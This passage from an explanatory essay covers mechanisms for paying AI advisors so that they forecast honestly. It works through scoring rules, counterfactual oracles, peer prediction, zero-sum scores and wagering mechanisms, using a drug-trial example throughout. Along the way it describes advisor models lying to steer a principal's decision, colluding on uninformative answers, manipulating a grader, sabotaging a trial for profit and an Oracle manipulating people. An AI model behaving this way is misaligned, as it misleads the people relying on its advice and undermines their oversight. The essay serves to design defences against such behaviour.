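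With three agents and the same deterministic rule, the first agent learned to forecast too high for both urns, and the later ones learned to correct for this. The final forecasts were about as accurate as under the lottery, but the first agent took most of the reward. This gives little reassurance about deterministic rules, because each agent had only twelve adjustable parameters and some were honest only because they failed to find the larger lie that would have been profitable. A more capable advisor could work out that lie directly.

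### Paying the advisor in shares

With a single advisor, the company can avoid the lottery by asking for a recommendation and paying the advisor a share of the result. Suppose a successful trial is worth $10 million and the company gives the model's firm 0.001 per cent of that, or $100. The firm expects $50 if the company tests A and $25 if it tests B, so it does best to recommend A. The firm still has a stake in the decision, but it wants the company to choose the better drug.

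Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Decision Scoring Rules*, prove that, apart from some edge cases, every score that rewards an honest recommendation amounts to giving or selling the advisor shares in the principal's project. The Brier score with a bonus of 1 for success, which the previous section used to align an advisor with the principal, is an example. For a report *r* and an outcome *y*, it pays

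2*ry* − *r*².

In effect, the advisor buys 2*r* shares, each worth 1 if the project succeeds, for a total price of *r*². The price of each additional share rises from 0 to 1, and the advisor buys until that price reaches what it expects a share to be worth. An advisor that gives the project a 0.5 chance of success buys one share for 0.25. The advisor's estimate of the project's worth can therefore be inferred from the number of shares it buys.

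The drug company can't use such a scheme to get a detailed forecast as well. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the score can strictly reward honest reporting of only one feature of the chosen action's outcome, its expected utility to the principal. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action has one certain outcome. Under a version of the Brier score that runs up to 1, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the advisor earns more by recommending the bad action. Any reward for describing the outcomes accurately gives the advisor a similar reason to recommend predictable actions. The company can therefore learn which drug is best and what its trial is worth, but the advisor has no strict incentive to give the right probability of a particular side effect.

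As with the bonus, the company must first put a value on every outcome. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a principal can give a single advisor a reason to recommend the action the principal prefers. This holds for a broad class of preferences, including maximizing expected value, but the reward must always depend on the principal's preferences.

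Shares are harder to use with several advisors. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the principal must not let any advisor "short-sell", meaning profit when the project goes badly, because that advisor would want the principal to choose a project that fails. This rules out correcting an overconfident forecast by lowering it, which is normal in a decision market. An advisor that does so earns more if the drug fails, so it holds a short position.

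Oesterheld and Conitzer's scores can strictly reward an advisor for honestly predicting evidence that the principal will see before acting, because the advisor's recommendation can't change that evidence.

### Scoring forecasts against a proxy

Suppose the company has run a laboratory test on drug A and kept the result secret. It could ask the models to forecast the result, pay them according to their accuracy, and use the forecasts to decide which drug to take to trial. The company's choice can't change a result that already exists, so the models have no reason to influence that choice. The company can also pay them without waiting for the trial.

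*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) develops this idea. The principal has a private signal about one of the actions, and each advisor has an independent signal of the same kind. The advisors take turns forecasting what the principal's signal would be for each action, and the principal pays them for improving the forecasts, as measured by a proper score. The principal then combines the final forecasts with its own signal and always takes the action that looks best.

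In their simulations, a signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An advisor that gives an action a chance *q* of success should therefore forecast a positive signal with probability 1/3 + *q*/3. If *q* is 0.5 for drug A and 0.25 for drug B, the honest forecasts are 0.5 and 0.417. The principal can calculate *q* from these forecasts if it knows how reliable the signals are.

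A noisy proxy weakens the reward for honesty. If a model pretends that A's chance of success is 0.2 instead of 0.5, its forecast of the signal moves only from 0.5 to 0.4. The lie worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01, compared with 0.09 if the company scored the forecast against a trial. A proxy can also miss something important, so a model that knows a drug will fail for a reason that a laboratory test can't detect gets no reward for saying so.

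Individual payments can also be unfair. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, an agent correctly reports good news about the better of two actions and earns nothing, because the principal's signal is about the other action. In their simulation with three agents, these unfair payments averaged out. After about 5 million training steps, the principal's decisions were as good as those of an ideal reasoner with access to every signal.

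If the principal has no signal of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one advisor a share of the principal's reward. This advisor gains from a good decision, so it reveals its signal, and the principal uses that signal to score the other advisors. The advisor with the share must not forecast or collude with the forecasters, because its signal determines their scores.

The principal can also ask two advisors for their signals and reward them for agreeing. This is a form of *peer prediction*, in which one advisor's report is used to check another's. The principal can pay before seeing any outcome, but the two advisors can agree to say "positive" every time. Wang and Pfeiffer use a remedy from Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, which subtracts the agreement expected between the advisors' answers to different questions. Two advisors who always say "positive" agree as often across different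 questions as on the same one, so they earn nothing. If the signals are as reliable as in the simulations and success is as likely as failure, honest advisors agree 5/9 of the time on the same question and half the time on different ones, so they earn 1/18 on average.

The remedy doesn't stop advisors from coordinating on something that varies from question to question. Two models could answer "positive" only when the drug's name has an even number of letters. They would look informative because they would agree on every question and their answers would vary. They might not need to communicate, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

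*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tests peer prediction on language models, scoring a model's answers by how well they help predict other models' answers. Across 85 domains, larger models received higher average scores, and in a comparison by domain the scores rose with accuracy. The theory guarantees useful scores only for models trained with the score as their reward, but the method also distinguished better answers from worse ones in models without this training. The training seemed to change models such as Llama very little.

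These results are encouraging for comparing models that aren't trying to game the score. They don't establish that the scores would stay informative if a group of capable models had a strong reason to raise them together. Model size is also an imperfect measure of quality. The experiments use it alongside accuracy to assess the reasoning behind an answer, on the assumption that larger models from the same family reason better.

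### Paying only when nobody reads the advice

A forecast can't influence a decision if nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use this fact to control an Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They worry that a capable Oracle would use its answers to manipulate people and gain more control over the world. In their *counterfactual Oracle*, an automatic process occasionally hides the answer from everyone and rewards the Oracle only when it does. The Oracle doesn't know in advance whether anyone will see its answer, so its best strategy is to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it.

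This removes the gain from self-fulfilling forecasts. In Chan's example, where publishing a forecast moves the chance of an event towards the forecast, the best report falls from 0.8 to the honest 0.7, because a hidden report can't affect the event. The scheme also gives a correct answer to the Covid question, where publishing any forecast made it wrong. If nobody reads the forecast, the government doesn't impose distancing, so the Oracle should predict a large outbreak. The government can then read the prediction and prevent the outbreak. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings in general, which people want to be self-defeating.

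Hiding the advice is not enough if the drug company would test A without it. The company would then learn nothing about B on those occasions, so a model could make any prediction about B without penalty. The company could fix this by tossing a coin to choose between A and B whenever it hides the advice. If it hid the advice once in every hundred decisions, it could follow the advice in the other 99. But this is another lottery over actions, with the same disadvantages. The company must sometimes accept a bad choice, and it must make the rare rewards a hundred times larger to keep the average reward the same.

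With several advisors, the company could hide one report at a time and decide using the others. The advisor who wrote it could not influence the decision that determines its score, provided the other advisors did not pass on what it said. The company would still have some advice.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the system plans within a model of a world where nobody reads its answer, and gives the answer that does best there. This version never hides a real answer, and the principal gives up no real decisions. But the principal depends on the system's model of that imaginary world being right, and can't check the answer against the imaginary outcome because the principal never observes it.

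### Settling advice written in natural language

Language models often give advice as free text, with plans, reasons and warnings alongside any probabilities. A second model may then grade the advice, which lets an advisor earn more by persuading the grader. Della Penna addresses this with *settlement factorization*. The principal first turns each text into an official record of its claims, so that two texts with the same content count as the same advice. It may use all the records to decide, but it pays each advisor according to an answer key, or *label*, that doesn't depend directly on that advisor's own report once the decision is fixed.

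In Della Penna's example, several providers compete to move a company's software to a new system. The company reads all their plans, chooses one, and later pays according to hidden tests, audits or other evidence that the chosen provider can't rewrite. Having a separate call to the same language model do the judging would not be enough if that call reads the provider's report or a summary the provider wrote.

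An ordinary proper score works here only if the advisor's report does not change the probabilities of the labels. Della Penna calls this *action-neutrality*. It holds if the principal can observe what every action would have led to, scores against a proxy that existed before the report, or makes the decision before reading the report. It fails if the principal follows the advice and sees only the chosen action's outcome, as the software company does when it runs its hidden tests only on the chosen provider's work.

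Factorization therefore doesn't remove the incentive to influence the decision. Another scheme, such as a lottery or a proxy, has to do that first. Factorization then protects the reward for honesty against an advisor that tries to influence its judge.

Della Penna calculates how much protection is needed. Let ε be the *leakage*, the largest difference in the probability of any verdict between the judge actually used and an ideal one that the advisor's report can't influence. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment. Leakage can then reduce the advantage of honesty over a given lie by at most

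2Lε.

Half of this comes from an advisor changing the judge's verdict, and half from an advisor telling the judge what it was already inclined to believe.

The dollar version of the Brier score ranges from $0 to $100, and reporting 0.9 instead of an honest 0.7 costs a model $4. A leakage of 0.05 could be worth up to $10, enough to make the lie profitable. To rule that out, the company must keep leakage below 0.02. Doubling all payments wouldn't help, because it would double the gain from influencing the judge as well as the cost of lying. Larger payments do help against an outside interest of fixed size, such as a firm's wish to see its own drug tested.

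The company could also use an ideal judge on a random share of occasions. Doing so more than 60 per cent of the time would reduce the leakage from 0.05 to below 0.02. The advisor must not be able to predict or influence when the company uses the ideal judge.

Della Penna also compares ways of paying a large group. Suppose a decision depends on two yes-or-no facts, and several advisors observe each fact with 2/3 accuracy. The principal follows the majority on each fact, so one advisor's report can change the decision only when the others who observed that fact are evenly split. If payments range from 0 to 1 and depend only on the shared decision and the true answer, honesty can earn an advisor at most 0.44 more than lying when there are three advisors per fact. With 51 advisors per fact, that limit falls to about 0.006. If the principal instead pays each advisor 1 for matching the majority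 of the others who observed the same fact, honesty's advantage rises from 0.11 with three advisors to about 0.33 with 51.

Paying for agreement brings back the problem of uninformative answers. Three honest advisors would each match the others 5/9 of the time, but if all three always said "yes", they would match every time and earn almost twice as much. Della Penna notes that factorization doesn't prevent collusion, and that excluding an advisor's own report achieves little if the same firm secretly runs several advisors.

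## Scoring advisors against each other

When several advisors forecast the same trial, its outcome is equally unpredictable for all of them. A principal can therefore remove their incentive to influence its decision by paying each advisor for how much better its forecast was than the others'. Hudson proves that this works if all the advisors have the same beliefs. The principal can then take its preferred action every time and get honest forecasts for it, without a lottery, a proxy or a value for every outcome. Othman and Sandholm had proved that no symmetric score can do this with one advisor.

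### The zero-sum score

Suppose *n* advisors have each forecast every action, and the principal has taken one action and seen the outcome *y*. Let *r*ᵢ be advisor *i*'s forecast for that action, and S any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. The advisor receives the *zero-sum score*,

S(*r*ᵢ, *y*) − (1/(*n* − 1)) · Σ S(*r*ⱼ, *y*),

where the sum runs over all the other advisors *j*. This is the advisor's own score minus the average score of the others, and the payments always add up to zero. Hudson also allows an extra payment that depends only on the other advisors' reports, such as a flat fee, because an advisor can't change it with its own report.

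The score S should have a finite range, as Hudson and colleagues specify. Under the logarithmic score, two advisors that both gave probability zero to what happened would each score minus infinity, and the difference between their scores would be undefined.

With two advisors and the Brier score, the first advisor's expected payment is

(*r*₂ − *q*)² − (*r*₁ − *q*)².

The term −*q*(1 − *q*), which made a single advisor prefer predictable actions, is the same in both scores, so it cancels and leaves only the two errors.

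In Othman and Sandholm's example, option 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and option 2 with probability 0.25. There are now two advisors, and one of them, the rival, reports honestly. The principal believes the most favorable forecast for each option and chooses the option that looks best on those forecasts. Hudson calls this rule *optimistic* in the first version of the paper.

| Advisor's forecasts for options 1 and 2 | Option taken | Advisor's expected Brier score | Rival's expected Brier score | Advisor's expected zero-sum score |
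|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (honest) | 1 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 1 | −0.340 | −0.250 | −0.090 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 2 | −0.255 | −0.188 | −0.068 |

A single advisor gained by reporting 0.2 for option 1, because the principal then took option 2 and never tested the lie. With a rival forecasting 0.5, option 1 stays ahead, so the principal takes it and the lie lowers the advisor's score by 0.09, or $9 in the dollar version. The advisor can still get the principal to take option 2 by overstating option 2's chances, but it then loses on that forecast.

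Under other decision rules, an advisor can sometimes change the decision without gaining or losing anything. Suppose the principal averages the two forecasts, and the true chances are 0.4 for option 1 and 0.25 for option 2. If one advisor reports 0 for option 1, the average falls to 0.2 and the principal takes option 2. That advisor's Brier score rises from −0.24 to about −0.19, but the rival's rises equally, so the advisor's payment stays at zero.

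Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the chance is 90 per cent without the extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the unit asks for a single figure, a forecaster paid for accuracy does best by saying exactly 70 per cent, so the patient gets no extra care. If the unit asks for one forecast with the care and one without, the forecaster can claim that the care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The unit then withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.09 instead of −0.16.

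This lie fails when there are two forecasters, an optimistic decision rule and the zero-sum score. The honest rival forecasts a 20 per cent risk if the care is given, so the unit provides the care, and the liar loses more than 0.49 on average.

### Why the best option wins

A score and a decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper for several advisors if honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, every equilibrium leads to the principal's preferred action, and the incentives for honesty are the same as for a single advisor. Hudson's main theorem is that the zero-sum score and the optimistic rule together have this property when there are two or more advisors and they all know the true probabilities.

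The proof starts from the fact that an honest advisor never expects to lose, because no other forecast has a higher expected score than the true one, whichever action the principal takes. An advisor that expected a loss would therefore switch to honesty. Since the payments add up to zero, every advisor must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. So a set of reports can't be an equilibrium if any advisor could expect a profit by changing its own report.

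Suppose the advisors overrate a bad option so much that the principal takes it. In the example, both might forecast 0.6 for option 2. If one of them lowered its forecast to the honest 0.25, the principal would still take option 2, because it believes the other advisor's 0.6. The honest advisor would then expect to win 0.35², or about 0.12. With any number of advisors, as long as one overrates the option enough for the principal to take it, another can profit by telling the truth about it.

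Now suppose an advisor underrates the best option, for instance by forecasting 0.2 for option 1. Another advisor can honestly report 0.5. The previous step ruled out overrating, so no other option looks better, and the principal takes option 1. The honest advisor expects to win 0.3², or 0.09.

In equilibrium, then, no advisor underrates the best option and no other option looks better, so the principal chooses the best one. Each advisor receives a strictly proper score for that option, minus an amount based on the others' scores, which it can't change.

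The proof also holds when the principal cares about side effects, delays and costs as well as success or failure, as long as the principal can rank the forecasts.

### What the principal learns about the options it rejects

The advisors have only a weak incentive to be honest about options the principal doesn't take, since most lies about those options don't reduce an advisor's payment. An advisor also has little reason to study an option it is sure the principal will reject.

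Hudson points out that a very large lie is still risky, because a rival can get the principal to test it. Suppose both advisors forecast 0.5 for option 1. A rival can get option 2 taken by forecasting slightly more than 0.5 for it, with an error of about 0.25. The rival profits if the other advisor's forecast for option 2 is off by more than that. Under the Brier score, an equilibrium forecast for option 2 can therefore be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so the principal learns little from it except that option 2 is no better than option 1.

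The limits are tighter for an option that is nearly as good as the best one. If option 2's true chance were 0.45, the rival would need an error of only 0.05 to get it chosen, so the other advisor's forecast would have to be between 0.40 and 0.50.

The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast near zero more heavily, so it raises the lower limit in the original example from 0 to about 0.08.

Being honest about everything is always one of the equilibria, so an advisor has no reason to deviate if the others are honest. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the advisors will reach this equilibrium.

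### Other ways to combine the forecasts

The optimistic rule is hard to obey when advisors disagree. If two models give a drug a 0.3 chance of success and a third gives it 0.9, the drug company has to act on the 0.9 and ignore the other two. Such disagreement never happens in equilibrium if the models have the same beliefs, but real models make mistakes. Hudson accepts that a principal may be unwilling to ignore so much information, and considers several other decision rules.

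The principal could average the forecasts for each option and take the option with the best average. Hudson proves that this is quasi-strictly proper with two advisors if the principal's preferences satisfy a condition called *independence*. Independence requires a principal that prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third gamble. A company that maximizes its chance of success satisfies the condition. Rejecting any drug with more than a 1 per cent risk of a fatal side effect, however effective, violates it, because mixing in a safe drug could bring a rejected drug below the limit and reverse the ranking.

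With three or more advisors, averaging their forecasts can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose drug A has a 0.9 chance of success and drug B has a 0.6 chance, but all three models forecast 0 for A and 0.6 for B. The company tests B, and no model can change that decision alone. Even if one forecasts 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages are 0.33 for A and 0.4 for B. Each model has forecast B correctly and has an expected score of zero, so the reports are an equilibrium, and the company's chance of success is 0.6 instead of 0.9.

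With only two models, this wouldn't be stable. If one of them forecast 0.9 for A and 0 for B, the average forecasts would be 0.45 for A and 0.3 for B. The company would test A, and that model would win 0.81 on average for its honest forecast.

Two of the three models could also escape by acting together. If both forecast 0.9 for A and 0 for B, the company tests A and each wins about 0.41 from the third. Hudson therefore proves that averaging works with any number of advisors if groups of them can coordinate their reports. This assumption is unusual because coordination can also help advisors lie together.

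Another remedy, from the first version of Hudson's paper, is to leave one randomly chosen advisor out of the average on a small share of occasions. In the example, this share must exceed about 7 per cent for a model to gain by trying to get A tested whenever the company leaves out one of the other two. The model has to forecast about 1 for A and less than 0.4 for B, and the false forecast for B lowers its score whenever the company averages all three.

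A simpler rule is to pick one advisor at random and take the option it rates highest. Hudson proves that this is quasi-strictly proper with any number of advisors. In the example with three models, an honest model would get A tested a third of the time, winning 0.81 each time and losing nothing otherwise. The principal always takes the best option when the advisors agree, but when they disagree it has to trust one of them and ignore the rest.

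None of these rules strictly rewards honesty about the options that the principal rejects. With several advisors, the principal can strictly reward it, even without a lottery, by looking for disagreement. If the forecasts differ for any option, the principal takes one of the options on which they differ. Otherwise, it takes the option that looks best. Suppose two models both understate drug B's chance of success as 0.1 instead of 0.25. If either switches to 0.25, the disagreement gets B tested, and the model that switched can expect to win 0.0225. Hudson proves that honesty about every option is the only equilibrium under this rule.

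The rule is too fragile to use in practice. If two honest models agree about the better drug but forecast 0.25 and 0.26 for the worse one, the company has to test the worse one. Hudson notes that even slight forecast errors make the rule's choice of action random. Under the optimistic rule or averaging, small errors generally still lead to an action close to the best.

A partial lottery is more practical. With a zero-sum score, the lottery doesn't need to include every action, so the principal can restrict it to actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Suppose three drugs have chances of success of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The company tests the drug with the highest forecast 98 per cent of the time, and otherwise tests another drug whose forecast is within 0.1 of the highest. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under such a rule, the advisors forecast the first two drugs honestly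 and the company never tests the third.

The company also doesn't need to multiply the payments for rare choices, because honest advisors expect a payment of zero whichever drug it tests. But the incentive to forecast accurately is weak for a drug that the company rarely tests. If it tests the second drug 2 per cent of the time, an error of 0.1 in that drug's forecast costs an advisor about 2 cents on average in the dollar version.

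### No other symmetric score works

Hudson also proves a converse. If, for any consistent preferences the principal might have, some decision rule makes a symmetric score quasi-strictly proper, then the score must be a zero-sum score of the form above, apart from the extra payment that depends only on the others' reports. If honest advisors expected one action to pay them more than another, some principal would prefer the action that paid them less, and they would have a reason to steer that principal toward the other. The score must therefore cancel the effect of predictability for every possible pair of actions.

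Competition alone does not make advisors report honestly. Suppose the company gives a fixed prize to whichever of two models makes the more accurate forecast. Both put a drug's chance of success at 0.7, and one reports 0.7. The other can report 0.71 and win whenever the drug succeeds, which is 70 per cent of the time. The prize rewards this exaggeration because its size does not depend on how much better the winning forecast was. The zero-sum score pays the difference between the two advisors' scores, so exaggerating reduces an advisor's expected payment by exactly as much as it would under an ordinary proper score.

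The theorem does not rule out asymmetric scores, such as Oesterheld and Conitzer's payment in shares. Hudson concludes that honest conditional predictions are unlikely to arise by default, and that a developer who wants them must deliberately build in the zero-sum score.

### Searching through many options

A conditional prediction removes the forecaster's influence only if the action is specific enough. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. A forecaster who predicts that the diner won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap, and so affect whether they enjoy it. Similarly, "test drug A" leaves open the dose and the choice of patients, and a forecast could influence both.

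Listing every detail solves this but creates a huge number of options. Hudson shows that the principal can find the best option by repeatedly dividing them in half. Suppose the company has 1,024 combinations of drug, dose and patient group. It splits them into two sets of 512 and asks what will happen if it uses the same procedure to choose from each set. It keeps the better set and repeats the process, finding the best combination after ten comparisons.

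The advisors can work backwards from the last step, when the company compares two single combinations and takes the better one. A set is therefore worth as much as the best combination in it, and honest advisors forecast that value. The proof requires the extra payment in the score to be zero, because an advisor's early forecast can change the others' later reports, and so could change any payment that depends on them.

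An even shorter method takes a single comparison. The company first asks one advisor which combination the company will end up choosing, and pays for that prediction separately, without a zero-sum score. It then compares this combination with all the others as a group. This moves work from the company to the advisors, which have to figure out which combination a full search would select.

### When one advisor knows more

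All these results assume that the advisors have the same beliefs. Models from three different firms usually don't, and advisors who know different things can again have an incentive to influence the decision.

Suppose drug A has a 0.9 chance of success and drug B a 0.1 chance. One model has these figures, while its uninformed rival makes fixed forecasts of 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. If the informed model forecasts honestly, it wins on average by the square of the rival's error, which is (0.6 − 0.9)², or 0.09, if the company tests A, and (0.7 − 0.1)², or 0.36, if it tests B. The informed model therefore has an incentive to get the company to test B, where the rival's error is larger.

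If the informed model reports honestly, an optimistic company tests A. If it instead reports 0 for A and truthfully reports 0.1 for B, the most favorable forecasts are 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, both from the rival. The company then tests B, and the informed model's expected payment rises from $9 to $36. The company's chance of success falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which costs it $8 million on average if a successful trial is worth $10 million.

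The company's records would even make the lying model look good. It predicted that B would probably fail, the company tested B anyway, and B usually fails. The records don't show that the model lied about A.

The decision rule can limit the damage, depending on the rival's forecasts. The table compares the case above with one in which the rival also ranks the drugs correctly, forecasting 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. The payments are the informed model's expected zero-sum score in dollars.

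| Decision rule | Rival's forecasts for A and B | Payment for honesty | Payment for the best lie | Drug tested if the model maximizes its pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.6 and 0.7 | $9 | $36 | B |
| Average | 0.6 and 0.7 | $9 | $36 | B |
| Random advisor | 0.6 and 0.7 | $22.50 | $36 | B |
| Optimistic | 0.7 and 0.6 | $4 | no profitable lie | A |
| Average | 0.7 and 0.6 | $4 | almost $25 | B |
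| Random advisor | 0.7 and 0.6 | $4 | no profitable lie | A |

If the rival ranks the drugs correctly, an optimistic company will still test A unless the informed model forecasts more than 0.7 for B, and that lie would lose the model more than it gained. A company that picks an advisor at random sometimes follows the rival and tests A, which exposes any false forecast for A. Averaging the forecasts doesn't protect the company in this way, because a forecast of 0 for A lowers the average so much that the company never tests A.

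The rival might anticipate this. Suppose it forecasts 0.7 for B because it thinks B's true chance is 0.9 (good) with probability 3/4 and 0.1 (bad) with probability 1/4, and it knows that the other model has found out which. The informed model then prefers a test of B only when B is bad, since the rival's error is 0.6 in that case and 0.2 when B is good. The rival should therefore expect the company to test B only when B is bad, and should forecast 0.1. But then its error would be largest when B is good, so the informed model would want B tested in that case instead, and neither 0.7 nor 0.1 is a stable forecast.

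This shows why private information is difficult for the theory. An advisor is paid to report how likely an action is to succeed *given that the principal takes it*, and the principal's choice reveals something about what the other advisors said. An uninformed advisor also expects to lose money to a better-informed one, so it may refuse to take part unless it is paid a fee.

Hudson lists weakening the assumptions about shared information as a goal for future theory. Hudson also conjectures that advisors who start from the same assumptions and repeatedly make public forecasts would converge on what they would believe if they pooled all their evidence. Nobody has proved this, and an advisor might lie in an early round to mislead the others into making bigger mistakes later.

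Small differences in knowledge create small incentives to change the decision. If the rival's errors are 0.02 for one drug and 0.03 for the other, the informed model gains at most 5 cents by changing the decision. But the principal may lose much more than that. Hudson has said it isn't known how small the gap between two models must be to get honest behavior.

A principal can avoid the problem by using one model for all the advisors. Hudson considers private information less worrying in that case, and saw no dishonesty in a small simulation where random variation gave two copies of the model slightly different forecasts. Hudson and colleagues still assume in their 2026 paper that the experts share the same beliefs, and they use the same model for every expert in their experiments so that all have the same information.

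The remedy of using copies of one model gives up one of the main reasons for asking several advisors, because a second copy brings no new evidence. The second copy does give the first an incentive to be honest, but it may also be easier for copies to coordinate on a lie. Models from different firms might have different information about the drugs, but the proof that advisors will be honest doesn't apply to them.

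### Subsidies and dividing the task

A principal that subsidizes the competition can accidentally create an uninformed rival. Caspar Oesterheld pointed this out in a comment on an early version of the zero-sum proposal, which he compared to a conditional prediction market without a subsidy. In a subsidized market, the principal supplies the starting forecast, so the advisors prefer the action for which that forecast is most wrong.

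Suppose the company starts with a forecast of 0.5 for each drug and pays each model for improving on it, measured by the Brier score. If the true chances are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, honest models earn nothing on average when the company tests A and 0.0625 when it tests B. They therefore have the same incentive to steer the company toward B as a single advisor had. A forecast of 0.5 always gets a Brier score of −0.25, so measuring improvement from it only adds a constant to the ordinary score.

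Without a subsidy, the advisors can win money only from each other. If they all have the same beliefs, they expect to earn nothing for their work, whichever drug the company tests. A flat fee can cover their costs without favoring either drug, because it doesn't depend on the company's choice or on how much the advisors improved a starting forecast.

Oesterheld also asked whether the principal needs the zero-sum score, and proposed dividing the task between two advisors. One recommends an action and receives a share of the result. The other forecasts the outcome of the recommended action and receives an ordinary proper score. The recommender wants the best result, and the forecaster can't change the recommendation, so both have a reason to be honest. This holds even if their beliefs differ, so the scheme avoids the counterexample with drugs A and B. However, the scheme doesn't combine their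 evidence, so the principal acts only on what the recommender knows.

Hudson replied that Oesterheld's proposal requires the principal to specify its utility function, meaning the value it puts on every outcome, and that a principal that could do that properly could skip the forecasts and train an AI to maximize the function directly. Oesterheld answered that the principal only has to value the outcome that occurs, after seeing it. Under the zero-sum score, the principal has to compare probability distributions over outcomes, which may be much harder.

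Hudson thought it much safer for a person to choose an action while looking at its predicted outcomes than for a stated utility function to effectively determine the choice. A system that maximizes a stated function may push towards outcomes that the function fails to penalize. Oesterheld thought a principal could look at predicted outcomes under either scheme. He also worried that judging forecasts instead of results would encourage advisors to find actions whose forecasts merely look good. For example, a drug company might overlook one serious side effect in a list of a thousand possible outcomes, but would probably notice it if it occurred in the trial.

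Oesterheld accepted that the zero-sum score has one advantage over his proposal, which works only if the principal wants to maximize an expected value. With the optimistic rule, the zero-sum score also works for a company that rejects every drug with more than a 1 per cent risk of a fatal side effect. The choice between the schemes therefore depends on what the principal finds easier to state and on whether its advisors have the same beliefs. Oesterheld's scheme is safer for models from different firms, if the company can put a value on the result of its trial.

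### Advisors that can act on the world

The zero-sum score removes any gain from making the world more or less predictable for everyone, because all the advisors' scores rise or fall together. But it rewards an advisor for making an outcome predictable to itself alone.

Suppose two models each forecast a 0.9 chance of success for drug A, and one of the firms behind them can secretly ruin the trial. If it does, and its model forecasts certain failure, its expected score under an ordinary Brier rule rises from −0.09 to 0. Under the zero-sum score, which subtracts the rival's score from its own, the firm's expected payment rises from 0 to 0.81, making the sabotage nine times as profitable.

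If the rival learned of the sabotage in time, it would also forecast failure and the profit would disappear. The danger therefore comes from an advisor's private information about its own future actions. A model that can only submit forecasts can't exploit this, but many models now work as agents that write code, send messages and run experiments.

The same problem arises in prediction markets. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market in which two people trade on an outcome and then help decide it by voting. The vote determines what the trades are worth, so a trader may have a reason to change their vote. The model also allows for voters who do not trade, as in an election.

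Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study how to reward predictions without giving people a reason to cause harm. For example, employees who bet on whether their company will release a new product successfully might sabotage the release to win. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it doesn't encourage actions that harm the principal, and they identify all the proper scoring rules with this property.

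Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a principal-aligned mechanism costs more than one without this protection by a factor proportional to the number of advisors. That factor could be ten times as large for a company that consults fifty models as for one that consults five. The zero-sum score costs the principal nothing, but it doesn't offer this protection.

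## Wagering mechanisms and the properties they cannot combine

Hudson's zero-sum score has the same form as a rule in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). Their rule is for groups of forecasters whose reports don't affect any decision. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, plus any subsidy the principal has fixed beforehand. Kilgour and Gerchak intended the rule for bets among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* (Johnstone, 2007) describes the forecasters as sharing a reward pool whose size the principal sets in advance, possibly at zero.

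A fixed pool matters to a principal that pays in money. Under the dollar version of the Brier score, an honest forecast for a drug with a 0.7 chance of success costs $79 on average, so consulting fifty models would cost $3,950. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, the less accurate models pay the more accurate ones, and the principal's bill doesn't depend on how many models it consults.

But the rule has two weaknesses. It exposes every advisor to the same possible loss, so a small firm can't choose to risk less than a large one. A firm can also earn more by entering the same model under several names. Suppose a firm expects to win $9 against two rivals. If it enters twice, the rule compares each entry with the two rivals and the firm's other entry, and the firm expects to win $12 in total. As it adds more names, the expected total approaches $18.

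### Adding stakes

A *wagering mechanism* lets each advisor choose how much to risk. The advisor reports a forecast and a stake, which is the most it is willing to lose, and the payouts depend on everyone's scores and stakes. The best-known example is the *weighted-score mechanism*, which Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2014), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms*, developed from a conference paper of 2008. Let *w*ᵢ be advisor *i*'s stake, W the sum of all the stakes, and S a strictly proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1. The advisor's payout, after subtracting its stake, is

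*w*ᵢ · [S(*r*ᵢ, *y*) − (1/W) · Σ *w*ⱼ · S(*r*ⱼ, *y*)],

where the sum runs over all the advisors, including *i*. The advisor wins if it scores above the stake-weighted average and loses if it scores below. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, it can't lose more than its stake.

Suppose three models forecast whether the trial of drug A will succeed. They report probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and stake 1, 2 and 1. Each model's score is 1 minus its squared error. If the drug succeeds, the models score 0.96, 0.84 and 0.51, and the average weighted by stake is 0.7875. The last column of the table shows each model's expected winnings under its own belief, assuming it reported that belief truthfully.

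| Report | Stake | Payout if the drug succeeds | Payout if the drug fails | Payout the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.1725 | −0.2775 | 0.0825 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.2775 | 0.2725 | 0.1075 |

The payouts add up to zero in both cases. Each model's payout is the sum of its results from separate bets with each of the other models. In each bet, the model with the lower score pays the other the difference between their scores, multiplied by the product of their stakes and divided by W. If the drug succeeds, the first model collects 0.06 from the second and 0.1125 from the third, for a total of 0.1725.

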